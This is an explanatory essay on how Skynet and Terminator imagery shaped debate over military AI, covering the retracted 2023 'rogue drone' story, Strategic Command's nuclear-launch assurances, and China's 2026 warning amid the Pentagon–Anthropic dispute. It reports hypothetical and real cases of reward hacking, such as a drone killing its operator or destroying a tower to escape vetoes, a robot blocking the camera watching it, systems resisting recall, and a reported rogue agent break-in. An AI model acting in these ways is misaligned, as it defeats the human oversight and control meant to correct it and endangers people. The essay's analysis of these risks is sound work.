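Journalists attended the summit, yet reports of the talk emerged only on Thursday, June 1, according to the South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. The article therefore probably triggered the coverage, rather than the speech. A Channel 4 fact check found that Vice's report had drawn tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours.

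The Air Force denied the test that same evening, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* records. In a notice added to the society's article on Friday, June 2, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke," that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way. But he did not withdraw the warning. C4ISRNET's *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes him saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome."

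"Mis-spoke" understates the error in a story that described two rounds of training and used phrases like "We trained the system." The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* raised the possibility that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton was the only source for the test, and he had retracted his account. He most likely described a hypothetical as if it had happened. Shanahan, by then retired, had guessed this when he first heard the story, which he took for the product of a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table."

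### Why a veto costs points

The story depends on reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favors whatever raised the score. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and none for anything else. It finds 10 sites, and the operator vetoes 4 of them. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys and 100 if it ignores the vetoes. Each veto it obeys means 10 fewer points, so training steers it away from obedience.

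Engineers could make the drone obey every "no" it receives, but if silence counts as permission, the drone can still score 100 points by preventing a veto from reaching it. The table compares three scoring rules.

| What the drone does | 10 points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points only for sites the operator approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys all four vetoes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
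| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 60 at most |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 100 | 60 at most |

Under the first rule, the drone can score more points by killing the operator. The 50-point penalty removes that incentive but doesn't cover the communication tower, which the drone destroys in the second half of Hamilton's story. The trainers could add a penalty for destroying the tower and still overlook the drone's own antenna. The last rule is better because the drone gains nothing by cutting off the operator.

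Other fixes create new problems. One reader of Fear of Landing suggested giving the drone more points for obeying a veto than for destroying a site. At 12 points for each obeyed veto, the drone would earn 108 points for obedience and 100 for defiance. But a rejected target would then be worth more than an approved one, and the drone would score highest by reporting places the operator is certain to reject, such as hospitals.

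Hamilton said that the system "started realising" the operator was in the way, which makes the drone sound as if it had worked out a plot. But a program of this kind could learn to attack its operator without self-awareness, hostility or any idea of what an operator is, if it happened to destroy the operator in some practice runs and then scored higher.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Paul Scharre gave a real example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023). A program learning to play *Tetris* was bad at stacking the blocks, but it learned to pause the game just before the last one fell, so it never lost. Scharre said such surprises rarely come from a program with some higher understanding "turning on its controller." Sandberg's warehouse robot, which learned to block the camera watching it, is closer to Hamilton's drone than the *Tetris* program is.

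*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) applies the idea to other weapons. In one scenario, an army tells a system to reduce the enemy's presence and measures success by how much gunfire microphones pick up. The system attacks construction sites and fireworks because silencing them also improves the measurement. In another, a unit ordered to defend a position at all costs treats its commanders' attempt to recall it as contrary to that order. Like Hamilton's scenario, these are hypothetical, so they explain the problem but don't show how common it would be.

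### Whether it could happen

The War Zone asked how the drone in Hamilton's account could have fired at all if it needed human approval for every lethal strike. Such a drone would gain nothing by killing the only person who could approve its strikes. Hamilton's account mixes this arrangement, in which the operator says "yes, kill that threat", with one in which the drone can attack unless it receives an order to stop through a tower.

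A real drone with a human in the loop in the strict sense cannot fire without approval, so a broken radio link leaves it harmless. It might still learn to exaggerate the evidence for a target, because each approval earns it points. A human veto gives much less protection, since jamming or a damaged antenna would remove it without any action by the drone. Scharre had already asked about drones that lose their link.

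The War Zone also asked why the trainers would deduct points when the drone attacked its own side instead of blocking such attacks, for example with a geofence, a boundary that the software will not let the drone's weapons cross. Shanahan told DefenseScoop, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described." He expected the reviews under Directive 3000.09 to catch any such fault before the military fielded a weapon.

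Shanahan and Hamilton were partly answering different questions. Hamilton was saying that a badly scored simulation could produce this behavior, which is right if the simulation lets the drone shoot at the operator. Shanahan was saying that such a drone would not get through testing and into service. That is a reasonable expectation for the fault in the story, which is now widely known, but it is less reassuring about the next fault, because a reviewer has to think of an attack on the tower before testing for it. Colijn and Podar make the same objection to a 2024 draft text from the CCW talks, which they say relies too heavily on testing.

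Shanahan called the thought experiment fictional "right now." Three years later, a rogue AI agent hacked into the startup Hugging Face, according to *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026).

### What the Skynet label did

The heading made a few paragraphs easy to find in the society's article, which takes about half an hour to read. Fear of Landing noted that people were sharing the excerpt under that heading. Other writers followed with their own references to *The Terminator*. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said that the Air Force had had its "own Terminator movie moment." Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* adapted Reese's warning about the Terminator in its subheading, which said that this AI "can't be bargained with."

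However, the headlines that Channel 4 collected from the biggest outlets did not mention the films. Vice's was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test," and Insider and Fox News used similar wording. The story was probably dramatic enough without a film reference, since a colonel in charge of AI testing had said "It killed the operator."

The timing also helped the story spread. In March an open letter had called for caution about powerful AI systems, and in the days before the story broke, technology executives and engineers had warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story might have interested only "a few niche communities." Sandboxx, a military news site, attributed the story's spread more to the films and accused news outlets of using the fear the films had created to attract clicks. Both explanations are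 plausible, and the headlines alone are not enough to tell which mattered more.

Most outlets corrected the story quickly. Vice's Motherboard updated its article at 7:30 on Friday morning and retitled it *USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator* (2023). The War Zone's new headline ends with "Thought Experiment," though the page's URL still describes the drone as going "full terminator." Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) led with the Air Force's denial. Task & Purpose added the denial at the bottom of its article but kept a headline that attributes the claim to the Air Force. Defence Connect's article has no correction.

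The corrections did not reach everyone. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, fact-checked an Instagram video posted on June 2, the day of the retraction, which claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own." That phrase reverses the lesson of Hamilton's story, in which the drone does what its score rewards and the fault lies with the people who wrote the scoring rules. TechCrunch made this point in an article that Fear of Landing quotes, comparing the drone to a dog that learns to bite everyone because its trainer shows it only bad guys and rewards every bite.

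The Skynet label also made the story easier to dismiss, because readers could decide that Skynet had not arrived and stop there. Legal Insurrection's *U.S. Air Force Shoots Down Story that AI Drone 'Killed its Operator'* did almost that, reassuring readers that "Skynet remains movie fiction" and joking that the only current hazard from AI seemed to be bad political ads. The retraction showed that one test had not happened, but it did not change the fact that software can exploit badly written rewards, as the *Tetris* program had already done.

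### A discredited warning or a famous one

"I think the damage was done," Shanahan told DefenseScoop. He said that people who distrusted the military's use of AI felt that the story confirmed their worst fears, and that the retraction did not change their minds. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, worried that the episode had complicated the Pentagon's efforts to show that it was moving cautiously. Gizmodo treated the story as an example of how hard it had become for an average listener to tell fact from nonsense about AI.

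Others saw some good in the story. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Killer robots on the march* (2023) predicted that many people who had seen the original report would miss the debunking, and added, "maybe that's not so bad." In Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the Air Force's denial missed the point, because a system does not need to work like Skynet to be dangerous. He compared Hamilton's drone to self-driving cars that brake when they change lanes. He also called keeping a human in the loop "window dressing" if the machine could push the human out.

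Specialists who doubted the story still saw value in the scenario. Scharre called it "a good thought experiment," and Probasco was glad that officers like Hamilton were worrying about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Michael Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official who had helped revise Directive 3000.09, said the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people thinking through safety problems early. Hamilton had said it came from outside the military, however, which weakens that claim.

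The case for useful publicity is stronger than the headlines suggest, because nearly every report, including Defence Connect's article under its Skynet headline, repeated Hamilton's explanation that the drone "got its points" by destroying targets. Although the story was false, anyone who read that far got a fairly accurate account of reward hacking. People who saw only the headline or the Instagram video got a story about a drone that rebelled. Nobody seems to have measured the size of each group, but headlines usually reach more people than the articles do.

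Shanahan wanted the Air Force to invite 20 defense reporters to meet Hamilton and hear how the military tests AI. Instead, when DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, an Air Force spokesperson sent a statement saying that the service had quickly clarified his remarks after "inaccurate reporting." Most of the reporters who covered the story had quoted Hamilton's words exactly as the society published them.

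## Strategic Command's assurances about AI and nuclear launch, 2022–2026

On November 19, 2024, General Anthony Cotton, the Air Force officer in command of STRATCOM, said that he did not want AI to launch nuclear weapons. He was speaking at CSIS, the think tank where Selva had discussed Terminators eight years earlier. STRATCOM took over the nuclear forces of Strategic Air Command, the "SAC" in "SAC-NORAD," which buys Skynet in the first film. As his example of what he was not building, Cotton chose the computer in *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a machine that nearly starts a nuclear war, rather than Skynet.

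### What Cotton wanted from AI

The misunderstanding began that October in Omaha, when Cotton told a defense intelligence conference that AI would give the United States "decision advantage" and strengthen deterrence, as Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also quotes him as saying that STRATCOM was developing "decision support tools" for urgent situations, but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." Some people heard only the remark about support tools. At CSIS, Cotton recalled reading that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, and said, "that's absolutely not what I said."

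He then described what he did want. The transcript, CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), covers four uses:

- AI would save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor" because his staff had no time to process it.
- It would speed up work on intelligence from satellites and other sensors.
- It would show him the condition of his own forces.
- It would shorten planning. If a president asked how to carry out an order, Cotton wanted to come back with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours."

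Without such tools, he said, STRATCOM might as well leave its new headquarters for a building with rotary phones.

He ruled out a machine that would present forces to the president. He called the WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, "that AI machine that everyone is scared about," and said STRATCOM did not have one and would not "ever" have one. In August he had already invited reporters to visit STRATCOM and see that it had no WOPR (Washington Times, 2024). He went further then, doubting that anyone would want a WOPR to decide on the use of "even conventional weapons" without humans in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require humans in the loop for such decisions.

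Cotton was describing a plan more than a working system. In October he had admitted that STRATCOM had "a long way to go" in combining its data, because the data was in incompatible formats.

### Other officials in 2025 and 2026

Three officers repeated the assurance at an Air & Space Forces Association symposium in March 2025, which TWZ attended. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, put it most plainly, saying that the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon and that anyone worried about this should not be.

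Major General Ty Neuman, who ran planning at the command responsible for Air Force bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the route an order takes from the president to the forces. He said signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and a human operator could not work out which path was safest. He also insisted on a human in the loop to make sure the data was right, because AI is only as good as its data.

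These two positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot tell which of a hundred paths an enemy has compromised will struggle to check the software that picks one. Gebara's promise doesn't address this problem, since routing happens after the president has decided. The third officer, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, acknowledged "challenges and risks" and proposed testing, validation and oversight. Her own examples, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, were much easier to check.

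Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept up the interest in technology, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). By September 2026, the most prominent claims that AI could speed up decisions concerned missile defense. In Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior military leaders foresee a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. The promises about nuclear launch do not cover firing an interceptor, which is a much less serious act than firing a nuclear missile.

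NORAD, the other half of Skynet's fictional customer, SAC-NORAD, does not control nuclear weapons. A promise about who decides on a launch therefore does not cover most of what AI could do at NORAD, including combining sensor data, which Pathfinder already does.

### The promises on paper

The policy predates Cotton's remarks. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress, urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The Biden administration made a broader commitment in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which required a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Cotton repeated the review's sentence in his 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra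 and Reiner quote at length, so the pledge survived the change of administration.

Gebara promised that a president will decide, but the word "informing" extends the written pledge to the warnings and analysis that a president relies on. How far it extends depends on which actions count as critical, which the pledge does not specify. Someone would have to judge, for example, whether a program takes a critical action when it dismisses a sensor reading as noise.

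Congress used narrower terms in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The section names three safeguards: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The second is relevant to Neuman's idea of letting AI route orders. None of the three covers the quality of the warning or advice that leads to the decision.

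At talks in Geneva in May 2024, China declined to match the American limit on AI in nuclear decisions. The Washington Times reported that Chinese officials argued that even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence. Six months later, three days before Cotton spoke at CSIS, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people should keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quotes the phrase from the White House's account of the meeting. Shanahan cites the agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. But the agreement is a short statement of principle, and neither country can inspect the other's software.

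Britain and France have made similar statements. Russia has not, though some of its officials seem to hold similar views. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which the United States and Russia opposed. The American vote was awkward, even though the resolution is not binding, because a White House official had said in 2024 that all countries should commit to keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions.

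The US government has also not settled what human control requires in practice. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and research groups. They knew of no agreed American guidance for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and no measure for comparing such a proposal with other ways to get the same benefit, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

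Cotton had told CSIS that he was probably one of the first commanders to write a document of dos and don'ts for AI. The document covers only his own command, and NC3 extends far beyond it. He counted about 205 systems, 68 percent of them belonging to the Air Force, and 110 people across the government who believed they had a vote on those systems. He had to call all of these people to Omaha to agree on a plan and a common vocabulary. A promise about "all actions" is difficult to keep unless somebody knows which of the systems use AI, and for what. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements that would turn the "broad political principle" into working safeguards.

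### A false alarm with a human in the loop

The assurance addresses the Skynet scenario well, since that scenario depends on a machine deciding to launch nuclear weapons, which American policy forbids. But a president can still order a launch because of a false warning.

The Federation's report gives the fullest account of this risk. It is not a neutral source, since the Future of Life Institute, which produced *Slaughterbots*, paid for the workshop, and the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote the chapter on how people respond to machines. But his main claim does not depend on anyone's view of AI, because automation bias is well documented in other fields, and some people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. Aguirre doubts that many officers would contradict a system that reported a nuclear launch. Petrov did so in 1983, but Aguirre considers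 such judgment rare and expects it to become harder.

More accurate software would help less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning program examines 10,000 harmless but ambiguous events a year, such as space launches and sensor faults, and that one real attack comes in a century, which the program is certain to detect.

| Share of harmless events it mistakes for an attack | False alarms in a century | Chance that any one alarm is real |
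|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 1 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | About 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 percent |

The best program is a worthwhile improvement because it raises 99 fewer false alarms than the worst. But its operators would come to trust it after seeing it classify hundreds of thousands of events correctly, even though an attack warning from it would be as likely to be false as true.

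A second, independent sensor can reduce false alarms as much as a hundredfold improvement in the software. If radar wrongly confirmed only one in every hundred false alarms, the worst program in the table would produce one confirmed false alarm in a century, the same as the best program by itself. This strongly supports the present practice of checking satellites against radar. It is also a reason to be careful with programs that merge many sensors into one picture. A merged picture is easier to read, but it could hide a disagreement between two sensors or carry one sensor's error into the whole.

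AI also has its own weaknesses. The Federation notes that attackers can fool a program with image changes too small for a person to notice, or tamper with its training data. Mishra and Reiner see real benefits in AI for NC3, but they expect it to remain difficult to build systems that resist such attacks and reason in a trustworthy way. They also note that military training data is scarce. Almost none exists for nuclear war, and Aguirre warns that a developer might fill the gap by having a language model invent crises and then training the same model on them. The model would then learn mostly from its own guesses about how leaders behave.

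A correct warning can still mislead because of how it is presented. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Federation's work on global risks, compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected." Both could describe the same satellite image. If software chooses the words and the color, it influences the decision even though it has no authority to make it.

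Some of these objections also apply to people, since officers misread data and an adviser can alarm a president with a badly chosen word. A few workshop participants thought AI might correct human bias and give leaders a more balanced analysis. Wolfsthal responds that the president's senior advisers are accountable in a way a program is not, because they have names and records, and many needed Congress's approval to get their jobs.

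The specialists saw little danger in using AI for maintenance and logistics in NC3, and were less concerned where people have time to check the results. They placed planning, targeting and decision support in a higher-risk group. Cotton's wish to offer a president options within minutes falls into that group, although he described it as planning and "not decision-making."

### Whether AI gives a president more time

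The best reply to these critics is that haste causes mistakes and AI can reduce that haste. If software sorts the data in one minute instead of five, the president has four more minutes to ask questions, call another leader or wait for radar. Faster analysis could also expose a false alarm sooner. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Some participants in the Federation's workshop agreed that more time to decide would be useful. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisited their argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

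The reply holds only if the time the software saves goes to the president. Other participants feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. If the software presents options in two minutes, advisers may expect an answer in three. An opponent who knows this may also feel pressure to act sooner. The whole crisis would then move faster without giving anyone more time to think.

In Cotton's example, a staff that needs two hours to prepare options cannot design a new response during a missile's flight, so the president has to choose among plans drawn up in advance. If AI cut the work to a few minutes, the president could ask for a new option while the missiles were in the air, perhaps a smaller strike than any on the list, but people would have only minutes to check it before the president ordered a nuclear attack. Cotton did not say he had such a situation in mind. In a slower crisis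 his tools would be safer, because the staff could use the time saved to look for errors.

The workshop's participants noted that a change of doctrine could gain time without AI, and the Federation recommended comparing such alternatives before adopting any AI system. For example, giving up the option to launch under attack would give a president far more time than software could save, at some risk to the missiles in silos. Whether to accept that risk is a question of nuclear strategy that AI does not resolve.

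Faster planning could also alarm Russia and China, which have long worried that the United States might destroy most of their nuclear weapons in a first strike and use missile defenses to stop the rest. Wolfsthal points out that good targeting software and rapid planning would make such a strike seem more feasible. The American promise that a human will decide does little to calm that fear, because a human could decide to strike first. The promise is more useful against another fear the Federation describes, that an opponent has connected its launch system to its warning sensors. Publicly denying such a connection is worthwhile even if the other side cannot verify the denial.

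### *WarGames* or Skynet

*WarGames* opens with a surprise drill in which some missile crews refuse to turn their keys. The government replaces them with the WOPR, a computer that has spent years simulating nuclear wars. A teenager dials into it, thinking he has found a game company, and starts a game as the Soviet Union. Officers at NORAD's headquarters see the simulated attack on their screens and prepare to retaliate. The machine's designer persuades the general to wait, and the officers then reach bases by phone that should have been destroyed. After that, the WOPR tries to fire the real missiles itself, but stops once it works out that nobody can win.

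*WarGames* was a risky choice for Cotton, who wanted to show that human control is enough. His promise rules out the final part of the film, where the machine tries to launch. But earlier in the film, people believe a false warning, and the human in the loop nearly starts the war. NORAD had already experienced something similar in November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on its warning displays as a real Soviet attack.

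Skynet would have been easier for him to reject because it has its own reasons for war and its operators understand the danger before it fires. Skynet fits the fear of a machine that turns on its makers. The WOPR is a better comparison for faulty software in a command center because it has no quarrel with anyone and cannot tell a game from a war.

People who write about AI and nuclear weapons refer to both Skynet and *WarGames*. Klare and O'Brien put Skynet in the titles of their articles on nuclear command, and Lowther and McGiffin named Skynet and the *WarGames* computer together in 2024. TWZ also cited both films, with *WarGames* first. In its headline about Cotton, Air & Space Forces Magazine told readers not to expect *WarGames*. In June 2026 The New Republic ran *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* with a picture from *WarGames* and a caption about a machine out of control. A month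 later Kellman and Bahr reported on "Skynet Day," but that event was an AI agent's break-in at a startup and did not involve nuclear weapons.

Skynet is one of several standard images for AI in nuclear command, along with *WarGames* and, when the subject is automatic retaliation, *Dr. Strangelove*. A handful of examples is too few to tell which film is more common in that context. Skynet has spread further because people also apply it to drones, robots, hacking and AI in general.

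It also needs less explanation. Before making his joke, Cotton told the CSIS audience that most of them might not recognize the film. The Washington Times and Air & Space Forces Magazine explained what a WOPR was, and TWZ also explained how to pronounce it.

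## China's warning of a "Terminator" future, March 2026

American officials had used machines from films to describe what they were not building, or what their rivals might build. On March 11, 2026, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defense ministry, applied the comparison to the United States. A reporter had asked him about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American technology companies' AI, and about US use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that such choices could make *The Terminator* come true.

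### The Chinese and English texts

The ministry's bilingual transcript lists four practices Jiang objected to: militarizing AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence war decisions too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these practices would weaken ethical restraint and accountability in war and might cause people to lose control of the technology. The transcript's two language versions differ in several places.

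| Subject | Chinese text, translated literally | The ministry's English |
|---|---|---|
| The film | Could "even" make the disaster scenes in the American film a reality | A "dystopia" shown in the film "could one day come true" |
| Human control | People should lead in military uses of AI | The same, plus a demand that "all relevant weapon systems" be under human control |
| American aims | "Absolute military hegemony" | "Absolute military dominance" |

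"Disaster scenes" suggests particular events, while "dystopia" suggests a lasting state of the world. Jiang didn't say whether he meant the nuclear war or the machines that hunt the survivors. The English also makes the danger seem more distant by adding "one day," which has no equivalent in the Chinese.

The missing sentence about weapon systems is probably less significant than it looks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already said in April 2025 that such systems "must be under human control," so the translators most likely added a familiar line for foreign readers.

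Most of the statement was familiar. An earlier defense ministry statement, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, also opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty. The reference to *The Terminator* gave foreign editors something new, and AFP's headline, *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026), focused on it. Chinese state media gave it less prominence. Xinhua's English report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), omitted it. Wu (2026), in *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*, a Chinese-language Global Times report, kept it but put American "hegemony" in the headline.

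AFP described the film as a story about robots fighting humans. Jiang never named Skynet, but his complaint about AI's influence over war decisions fits that command network better than it fits the Terminator robot.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand he was asked about began on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude was then the only one of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems, wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

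Its chief executive defended them on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He said the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had declined his offer of joint research to improve reliability. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

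Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made most of its case. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found 25 pages of restrictions in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on planning strikes. He asked the company about hypothetical attacks, such as hundreds of drones descending on a sleeping base or hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic was willing to make exceptions but wanted the Pentagon to call each time it needed one, which he thought unworkable for a department of three million people. Anthropic called that account "patently false."

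Both sides could accept a machine shooting down a missile, but they disagreed about who should set the limits on everything else. Michael thought the law and the Pentagon's own rules should set them, and that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, but held that a company may refuse to supply a product for a use it considers unsafe.

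Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. If so, the clause Anthropic wanted would have restricted the Pentagon little at the time. But Michael wanted to keep the option open, and said he needed a partner who would "work with me on autonomous," according to The Republic, which described his aim as competing with rivals such as China.

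The question to Jiang used the word "unrestricted," which was not quite accurate because the Pentagon was asking for all *lawful* uses. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since US law does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on them, by itself. Michael later combined the two ideas, saying the department had to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way."

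### Venezuela, Iran and the fear of a shutdown

Michael dated the breakdown to the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Truthout, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the military used Claude in the raid through Palantir, a defense software company. Michael said an Anthropic executive afterward asked Palantir how Claude had been used and implied that Anthropic might withdraw it. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters.

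Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as later recalling his alarm at the thought that, in the next fight, "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and troops were left at risk. He feared that a supplier could turn Claude off, or that Claude might refuse an order. This is nearly the reverse of the shutdown scene in *Terminator 2*, in which Skynet's operators try to turn it off and fail. A military that depends on software has reason to worry about both problems, and a safeguard against one can make the other worse.

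On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Amodei said had been reserved for US adversaries. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military still used Claude to help with the first strikes. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* reported that the formal designation followed on March 5 and that a memo the day after gave the military 180 days to remove the company's products.

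The scale of AI's role in Iran is clearer than its exact part in any one strike. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). On the day of Jiang's statement, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said the total was more than 5,500. He said AI tools had enabled work that used to take hours or days to be done in seconds, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," DefenseScoop reported.

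That total is about one target every three minutes, day and night, for twelve days. The rate does not prove careless approval, because many officers can work at once and may have chosen some targets long before the war. But it shows why having a human approve each strike does not fully answer Jiang's complaint about excessive influence. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, made a similar point about the Anthropic dispute in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The piece summarized the real risk as "generals over-trusting their dashboards."

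### Skynet in the American argument

Another official, Michael, had brought the films into the dispute before Jiang. In the Pirate Wires interview, published five days before Jiang's statement, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaks to the press concentrated on two subjects, "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world, and this mass surveillance stuff." He called both red herrings and used Skynet to make the other side's concern look exaggerated, as Nils Melzer had done with the Terminator in Geneva.

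Anthropic had given him little reason to, since Amodei's statement is about reliability and oversight and doesn't mention a machine that turns on its makers. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat who was drafting limits on AI weapons and surveillance, also used plain language. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) quotes him as wanting "commonsense safeguards."

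Gizmodo put "the Skynet problem" in its headline and traced the military's ambition to build such a system to a 1980s research program. New York Magazine titled an interview with Emelia Probasco *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026).

Washington does not appear to have publicly replied to Jiang. Cooper's assurance came out the same day, but he was talking about the war and did not mention Beijing.

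### How the dispute stood by late 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Fudan University's *Drawing the Line*, 2026). Michael said that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest that month (Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning*, 2026).

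Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts split over the designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and repeated Michael's fear, warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude.

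Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that seventeen former US officials from both parties supported Anthropic and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors." On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing by the full court was likely.

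A Senate committee's draft defense bill would bar the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, so the bill would write the existing standard into law, and the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. The bill would not include the stricter limit Anthropic had asked for.

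### China's case and China's conduct

Beijing does not oppose military AI. In its 2025 statement, the foreign ministry accepted that countries will go on "enhancing their legitimate defense capabilities," and asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. In a separate position document, the ministry called for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time and to remain responsible for what it does. Beijing wants the UN to lead in setting the rules. In its view, Washington was using its lead in AI to attack weaker states, and was discarding its own companies' safeguards to do it faster.

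Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), two scholars in Shanghai, warn that American military AI could encourage a preemptive nuclear strike, speed up escalation in a crisis and set off an arms race. American specialists also take these risks seriously.

But the two scholars recommend that China greatly expand its capacity for AI-enabled warfare while it promotes global rules. In comments published by Fudan University, Jiang Tianjiao, who has no connection to the spokesman's office, later criticized the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and warned that its push for military AI could fuel an arms race. His position is consistent if China is only responding to the United States, but American officials also justify their own programs as a response to China.

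The Chinese military has been seeking AI on a large scale. *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of its procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. The February 2026 report is listed with *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. The requests don't show what the military has received or how it will use it. Sun Bolin (2026), writing in a Chinese engineering journal, described AI as one of the pillars of a stronger military.

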